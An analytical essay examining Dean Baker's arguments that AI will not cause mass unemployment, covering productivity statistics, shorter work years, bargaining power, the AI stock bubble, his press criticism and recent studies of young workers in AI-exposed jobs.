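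The Golden Age is not a precedent for machines that replace nearly all labor. Machines then took over some tasks, but employers still needed people for the rest and for much of the new work that growth created, which gave workers bargaining power. If machines took over 90 percent of all work within 20 years and total output stayed the same, output per remaining hour of human work would rise tenfold. That is 12.2 percent a year, about four times the Golden Age rate.

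In September, Baker (2026) described this version of the argument in *It's Running Out of Workers Day at the Washington Post!* as the belief that AI "can do everything better than we can." He answered that there was almost no sign of this in employment, and that careful studies predict smaller productivity gains than those of 1995–2005. These are reasons to think near-total replacement is unlikely any time soon, but they don't show that workers would prosper if it happened.

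### Shorter work years

Baker's most distinctive reply is that productivity can rise without reducing the number of jobs if each person works less. Americans work an average of about 1,800 hours a year, compared with 1,690 in Canada, 1,500 in France and 1,330 in Germany. Baker (2026) made this point in October in *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, responding to an interview in which Gates predicted mass job loss.

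Baker's example starts with 150 million workers who each put in 1,800 hours, for a total of 270 billion hours. He supposes that AI raises productivity by a third over a decade and says the same output would then take 180 billion hours, or 1,200 per worker. The arithmetic is wrong. If output per hour rises by a third, the hours needed fall by a quarter, to 202.5 billion, or 1,350 per worker. Baker seems to have cut hours by a third instead. Getting down to 180 billion would take a 50 percent rise in productivity.

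The correction helps Baker's case, because a work year of 1,350 hours, or 45 weeks of 30 hours, is slightly longer than Germany's, while his 1,200 would have been about 10 percent shorter. Baker calls a one-third rise in productivity miraculous and far beyond what almost any economist predicts, but over ten years it requires growth of only 2.9 percent a year, roughly the Golden Age rate.

The table extends the example to larger gains, with output fixed and 150 million people employed throughout. It assumes that workers start at $30 an hour, or $54,000 a year, and that prices don't change.

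| Rise in productivity | Annual growth if it takes a decade | Total hours needed | Hours per worker | Hourly pay needed to keep $54,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 270 billion | 1,800 | $30 |
| One-third | 2.9% | 202.5 billion | 1,350 | $40 |
| One-half | 4.1% | 180 billion | 1,200 | $45 |
| Double | 7.2% | 135 billion | 900 | $60 |
| Tenfold | 25.9% | 27 billion | 180 | $300 |

Baker proposed in May to shorten working hours by requiring employers to pay overtime after 34 or 36 hours a week instead of 40, and by raising the premium from 50 to 75 percent. He would also require paid vacation. Congress and President Trump have instead removed income tax from the overtime premium, which Baker says encourages longer weeks.

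The foreign comparison shows that rich countries can manage with much shorter work years, but not that cutting hours creates jobs. Creating jobs this way is harder because workers are not interchangeable. Shortening a surgeon's week doesn't create an opening for an unemployed paralegal. Baker accepts that the real world is "never quite that simple."

Pay is a bigger difficulty. Under the October post, one reader asked whether employers would cut salaries if people worked 30 hours instead of 40. Another said that employers have kept the gains from productivity since the 1980s and will continue to do so. As hours fall, annual pay holds steady only if hourly pay rises as fast as productivity, as the last column of the table shows. If productivity rises by a third and pay stays at $30 an hour, each worker's income falls from $54,000 to $40,500. The 150 million workers lose about $2 trillion a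 year, although the economy produces as much as before. If the owners of the machines save most of that money, the result is the shortage of demand that Ford predicted, even with everyone employed.

### Bargaining power and ownership

Baker had largely conceded the readers' point a month earlier, in September, when he wrote that few American workers now have the bargaining power to win raises in line with productivity. He wants to restore that power, mainly through unions. Companies often stall after workers vote to unionize, and many new unions never get a first contract, so he would let an arbitrator impose one, as in Canada. He also complains that companies face only trivial penalties for illegally firing union organizers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* likewise recommends strengthening workers'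 bargaining position as the best AI policy.

Baker would also raise the minimum wage, which kept pace with productivity from the late 1930s to 1968. If it had continued to, it would now be close to $28 an hour instead of $7.25. He points out that unemployment was below 4 percent in 1968. But $28 is more than the median worker earns today, and the 1968 unemployment rate is weak evidence of how a minimum wage that high would affect employment.

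These policies work best when employers still need people. In Gates's example, a robot that costs $10 an hour replaces a worker who earns $20. If the robot does the job equally well, a union that wins $25 an hour only gives the employer more reason to buy it, and a strike would put little pressure on the employer. In the last row of the table, workers would need $300 an hour for the few hours still required. They might get it if employers couldn't do without their work, but they would be unlikely to if a machine could do it too. Baker's October claim that productivity gains from AI are a simple problem "no matter how large" therefore goes too far.

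Baker would protect individual workers through severance pay, for example two weeks' pay for each year of service. This would give companies a reason to retrain people instead of dismissing them. Like Gates's tax, it would make replacing a worker more expensive, but the money would go directly to the person who lost the job, and a new company that started out with robots would pay nothing.

If people became mostly unnecessary to production, income would depend on who owned the machines. Baker again proposes weaker patents and copyrights. Cheap copies of the technology would lower prices, but people without wages would still need income, and owners could still charge for data centers, energy and land. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI now favors giving citizens a stake in the wealth AI produces. Dario Amodei of Anthropic says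 long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor.

Baker does not object in principle to a basic income, but he doubts that Congress would pass one, since Democrats could not get even a modest increase in the child tax credit through the Senate when they controlled both houses and the presidency. He also notes that Musk, who promises everyone a high income, has fought to keep a union out of Tesla. Baker thinks shorter hours have a better chance because Americans already know the 40-hour week, though he expects any pro-worker law to face a hard fight.

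### The AI bubble

Baker thinks investors are making the same mistake as people who fear for their jobs. Wilkins's *Tech CEOs Say AI Is Ushering in an Age of Abundance* describes Baker's argument that AI companies' share prices make sense only if AI profits grow enormously within five years or other American corporations' profits collapse. Baker considers both very unlikely.

He sees the effects of the bubble in household spending. From 2013 until the pandemic, workers' total compensation equaled 75 to 76 percent of consumer spending. By the second half of 2025 it was below 72 percent. He estimates the extra spending at about $1 trillion a year, or 3 percent of GDP, and thinks inflated stock prices are supporting it. If stock prices fell, that spending could disappear along with much of the investment in data centers, which he expects would cause a recession. He would still like the bubble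 to burst soon because he thinks nearly everyone except "the AI whizzes" would benefit.

Whether AI companies are overvalued is a separate question from whether AI will replace workers. If several companies sell similar systems, competition may keep prices low, letting customers replace staff cheaply while investors lose money. The weaker patents Baker wants would make that outcome more likely. After the internet boom, technology shares crashed in 2000, yet productivity grew faster in the following five years than in the five before. A crash now would probably put many people out of work by weakening demand. Baker's spending policies could cure that kind of unemployment, but AI systems would still be able to do whatever they could do before the crash.

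## Baker's criticism of journalists, and how good the productivity check is

Baker wants reporters to check growth in labor productivity (output per hour worked) before they write that machines are taking jobs. In his February 2019 essay for CEPR, he named the New York Times, the Washington Post and National Public Radio (NPR) as places where the robot story "is constantly appearing," and he directs most of his corrections at those three.

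### The stories Baker corrected

In December 2014 an article in the Upshot section of the Times blamed robots and computers for the drop in employment over the previous decade. Baker replied in CEPR's *If Workers are Struggling to Keep Pace With Robots* (2014) that productivity had grown less than 1.5 percent a year in that decade, compared with 2.8 percent from 1947 to 1973. He thought the collapse of the housing bubble and a trade deficit of more than $500 billion a year explained the lost jobs much better. The productivity check works well here because the Times article was explaining something that had already happened across the whole economy.

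In April 2015 the Times warned that machines were taking the jobs of even highly educated workers. Baker replied for CEPR that productivity had grown less than 1 percent a year over the previous two years. He added that the weak economy was probably part of the reason, which makes the figure slightly weaker evidence against the warning. When business is slow, firms may keep staff who have too little to do, which lowers output per hour even if other firms are automating.

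The next month NPR's *Morning Edition* reported that tablets on restaurant tables would probably put servers out of work. In a post for CEPR (2015), Baker agreed that they would, but he objected that NPR made an ordinary case of productivity growth sound like part of a robot takeover. He posted BLS productivity figures for the restaurant industry, which are a better test of a story about servers than the national average.

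In October 2016, the Times ran a "Room for Debate" forum on automation. Baker compared it to planning a defense against Martians in CEPR's *NYT Devotes Room for Debate Segment to Dealing with Defense from Martians* (2016), and said productivity growth was then the slowest on record. But the Times also published an article by Baker the same day as the forum, with the productivity figures in its first paragraph, so its readers did get the other side.

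Around 2018 the Washington Post described a Chinese warehouse where four workers oversaw dozens of robots, and cited a McKinsey projection that automation could replace almost a third of jobs by 2030. Baker calculated that this meant productivity growth of just over 3 percent a year, about the Golden Age rate. (Holding output fixed gives 3.4 percent.) He was astonished that the Post had not connected the projection to economic growth, a link he called "definitional." Adding labor force growth of 0.4 to 0.6 percent would put GDP growth well above 3 percent.

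The check is not quite true by definition, because Baker used growth in the labor force instead of growth in hours worked. That assumes displaced workers find other jobs, which people who fear mass job loss doubt. If a third of jobs disappeared and nobody hired the people who had held them, productivity would soar but GDP would not grow. Baker would reply that governments can create enough demand to prevent this, but that is an argument about policy and doesn't show an arithmetic error by the Post.

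In 2023 the Times profiled Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI who had just left Google. Hinton worried that chatbots could replace paralegals, personal assistants, translators and others who do rote work. Baker said that Hinton was implying a massive rise in productivity growth, which would reduce inflation and make the aging of the population much easier to afford. Baker inferred a lot from a few occupations and a remark that AI "might take away more than that." He did not argue this time that productivity was growing too slowly for the story to be true.

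Hinton's claim was also about the future, so past productivity figures cannot rule it out. Nor do these figures always settle claims about the present. WBUR's *Is Automation Helping Or Hurting The U.S. Economy?* (2017) introduced a radio segment on two economists who believed that productivity growth was very low and that automation was putting people out of work, and that those people were not finding new jobs. Baker treats low productivity growth as evidence against job losses from automation, but both can happen at once.

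### Too few jobs and too few workers

Baker also complains that the same publications warn of opposite problems. In 2024 the Times reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was promoting a guaranteed income because he feared that AI would cause mass unemployment. Baker pointed out in *AI, Guaranteed Income, and the "Which Way Is Up?" Problem* that leading outlets also worry that falling birth rates will leave too few workers, and say that the country needs immigrants to fill jobs.

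In September 2026 the Washington Post ran a column by Nicholas Eberstadt of the American Enterprise Institute, who expected low birth rates and the clampdown on immigration to shrink the population. Baker wanted the paper to require anyone who fears a shortage of workers to explain why people who fear a shortage of jobs are wrong, though he did not mind it publishing both views. In ZNetwork's *The reign of the robots* he compared the two fears to expecting record rains and a severe drought, which "cannot occur at the same time."

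But a country can have too few workers at one time and too few jobs at another, or both at once in different occupations. Children born in 2026 will mostly start work in the 2040s, so low birth rates today have little bearing on whether AI will leave people without jobs in the 2030s. Health care and social services accounted for most American job growth in the year to November 2026, while insurers were cutting staff, and a laid-off claims clerk cannot become a nurse in a few months.

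A shortage of workers can also cause automation. The Post's warehouse story reported that China's one-child policy had made vacancies harder and more expensive to fill, which gives a company a good reason to buy robots.

Pensions are a harder case for Baker. He argues that rapid productivity growth would eliminate Social Security's shortfall if average wages rose nearly as fast as productivity, as he says they largely have in the past. But taxes on wages pay for most of Social Security, so if machines replaced so many workers that total wages fell, the program could run short of money even in a very productive economy. Someone who worries about both AI and the cost of an aging population is therefore not necessarily confused, although Congress could cover the shortfall by taxing other income.

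Baker is right that the whole economy cannot have too many workers and too few in the same year. But Eberstadt and Altman make separate predictions, and a newspaper can report both without contradicting itself. Baker's criticism fits Elon Musk better. In October 2026, Baker wrote that Musk predicts unimagined wealth from AI and also warns that government debt is bankrupting the country.

### Walker's attack on the statistic

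Tom Walker, who blogs as "Sandwichman," thinks the productivity figures are too flawed to serve as a check. He wrote *Dean Baker is Clueless On Productivity Growth* (2017) in response to Baker's column on Gates's robot tax. Walker cited Harry Magdoff, who helped pioneer productivity measurement in the 1930s and later called the aggregate figure "statistical flimflam."

In a 1980s article, Magdoff and Paul Sweezy accepted that productivity might mean something in a typing pool, where the work is repetitive, but asked how anyone could measure the output of a nurse, a teacher, a firefighter or a short-order cook. In most services the quality of the work changes along with the quantity, so there is no constant unit to count. Often the service is the labor itself, so nobody can measure the two separately.

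Walker's other objection was political. He drew on a history by Fred Block and Gene Burns, who found that New Deal researchers had developed productivity figures partly to justify generous wages. By the late 1970s, business and political leaders were citing slow productivity growth as a reason to restrain wages, cut regulation and limit public spending. Walker concluded that the statistic had helped the people who kept workers from sharing in the gains. Baker could accept this argument, since he also blames policy for how the gains were divided. The argument also has no bearing on how fast machines are displacing people.

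Baker does not appear to have replied to Walker. He had, however, addressed the measurement problem in the Times five months earlier, writing that the BLS data were "not perfect" but were not off by 2 to 3 percentage points. He gave no evidence for this, but he was right to focus on the size of the error. The official figure would have to be almost two points too low every year for the true rate from 2006 to 2016 to have matched the Golden Age. The error would also have to be new, because a constant error would have lowered the earlier figures just as much. Walker did not argue that measurement had become that much worse.

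Some of Magdoff and Sweezy's examples also matter less than they seem to, because the headline series leaves out government and nonprofit institutions. It excludes city firefighters, public school teachers and many nurses, but still includes cooks, cashiers and waiters.

One reader defended the figures in a comment under Walker's post, saying that they had used labor costs per unit of output to predict corporate profits for more than a decade and that the equation still worked. Walker answered that the data could be consistent without measuring anything that deserved the name "productivity." That is fair, but Baker only needs a number that rises when firms make the same things with fewer hours of work, not a perfect measure of human usefulness. The official figure does that reasonably well for cars, but less well for services whose quality is changing.

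### How displacement can escape the average

Baker would still have a bigger problem even if BLS measured everything perfectly. Suppose 100 workers make 10 units each, or 1,000 in total, and automation then lets five of them do work that used to take ten. The effect on national productivity depends on what the other five do next.

| What the five displaced workers do | Total output | People working | Output per worker | Change in productivity |
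|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find jobs making 10 units each | 1,050 | 100 | 10.50 | +5.0% |
| Find jobs making 5 units each | 1,025 | 100 | 10.25 | +2.5% |
| Find jobs making 2 units each | 1,010 | 100 | 10.10 | +1.0% |
| Stay unemployed | 1,000 | 95 | 10.53 | +5.3% |

Machines displace the same five people in every row. If everyone finds another job, productivity growth equals the share of workers displaced multiplied by how productive their new jobs are relative to the old ones. The worse the new jobs, the smaller the rise in productivity, so the check is poor at detecting moves into much worse jobs. It works best for detecting technological unemployment, because the hours of displaced workers who stay unemployed drop out of the calculation.

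This could matter for the slow years after 2005. If displaced workers moved to jobs that were half as productive, growth of 1.3 percent a year would be consistent with about 4.2 million displaced workers out of 160 million, twice as many as if their new jobs were equally productive. Such moves would also make low-paid occupations grow, as they did in the 2000s, a fact Baker uses against the theory of job polarization. But weak demand has the same effect, since people take worse jobs when better ones are scarce, and Baker has good independent evidence that demand was weak.

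More recently, the Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) reports that employment among new college graduates from the majors most exposed to AI initially fell by 5 percentage points, and their earnings by 13 percent. Part of the cause was a shift into lower-paying sectors. A graduate who trained as a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed and adds to output, but adds less than they would have as a programmer.

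### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of this kind comes from Brynjolfsson, who now runs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees at any time. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with, and compared employment by age.

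Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the three least exposed groups it rose about 10 percent. Employment in the most exposed groups was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed groups (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

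This gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people. Layoffs and resignations became less common among young workers, and fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to assist their own work. This is some evidence against Baker's view that assisting workers is generally another way of displacing them.

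However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree with Baker about the economy as a whole. They found no sign of widespread displacement, and total employment grew about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

An effect this concentrated could easily go unnoticed in the productivity figures. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10 percent of the sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the exposed jobs. The shortfall therefore comes to at most about 1.2 percent of all jobs over more than three and a half years, or roughly 0.3 percent a year. Even if AI caused the entire shortfall and everyone affected found an equally productive job, annual productivity growth would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points. That is too small to detect in a series that often moves by more than a point from one quarter to the next.

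It is uncertain whether AI caused the gap. Without adjustments, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Once the researchers accounted for how many workers in each occupation had degrees, the difference shrank to about 9 points. Also accounting for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Education might explain the gap instead of AI, or AI might have more effect on occupations with many graduates because it is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

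Timing is another reason for doubt. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes two papers in which hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. With added controls, the decline for young workers becomes noticeable only in 2024, when AI is a more plausible cause. Since 2022, unemployment has risen 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed workers and 0.85 among the least exposed. A 2026 review by Brookings, a Washington think tank, calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature.

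Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a jump in unemployment when the class of 2026 entered the job market. Using the government's monthly household survey, they compared June through August with the same months in earlier years, because unemployment among recent graduates is always higher in summer. They found no spike, and no significant increase relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but the increase in 2026 was still not significant.

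This result is evidence against a sudden collapse in work for graduates, but weaker evidence against the Stanford finding, because a graduate who gives up on software and takes a restaurant job is not unemployed.

### Baker's own check by sector

Baker has also looked at individual industries, in addition to the national average. In his December 4, 2026, post on the November jobs report, he went through the industries where he would expect AI to have the greatest effect.

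| Sector | Change in jobs over the year | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | −77,200 | −2.6 |
| Motion pictures | −15,900 | −4.9 |
| Publishing | −14,500 | −1.6 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | +103,600 | +1.0 |

Baker considers insurance the one major sector where substantial job loss from AI is plausible. He thinks mergers are also a major cause of the losses in film and publishing. Professional and technical services, which include law, accounting and much computer work, have added jobs every month since March. Together the three shrinking sectors lost about 108,000 jobs, less than 0.1 percent of the national total, and professional services gained almost as many.

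These figures are hard to reconcile with AI already replacing professionals on a large scale. But they count everyone in an industry, from receptionists to partners, so a consulting firm that employs eleven more experienced people and ten fewer graduates appears to be growing. Job counts also don't show why an industry is shrinking. If insurers handle the same number of policies with 2.6 percent fewer people, they have become more productive, but they may not have if they lost customers. Baker's 2015 restaurant post was a better test in this respect because it used the industry's own productivity.

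Baker also reports that unemployment among college graduates fell to 2.4 percent in November, the lowest since January 2025. That rate covers graduates aged 25 and over, so it leaves out most of the Stanford study's youngest group. SIEPR reports that unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. The share of all graduates with a job has fallen 1.3 points in two years, which Baker attributes largely to retiring baby boomers.

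The monthly totals also give little support to either side. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October, and the government raised its August and September figures by a combined 84,000, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). Payrolls then shrank by 6,000 in November. Baker argues that with almost no net immigration, normal growth is now only about 30,000 to 60,000 jobs a month, so a small loss is disappointing but not alarming. In September, Baker (2026) listed college graduates among the workers facing a weaker job market in *Five Takeaways from the August Jobs Report*, but in December he wrote that the November figures had reversed the decline.
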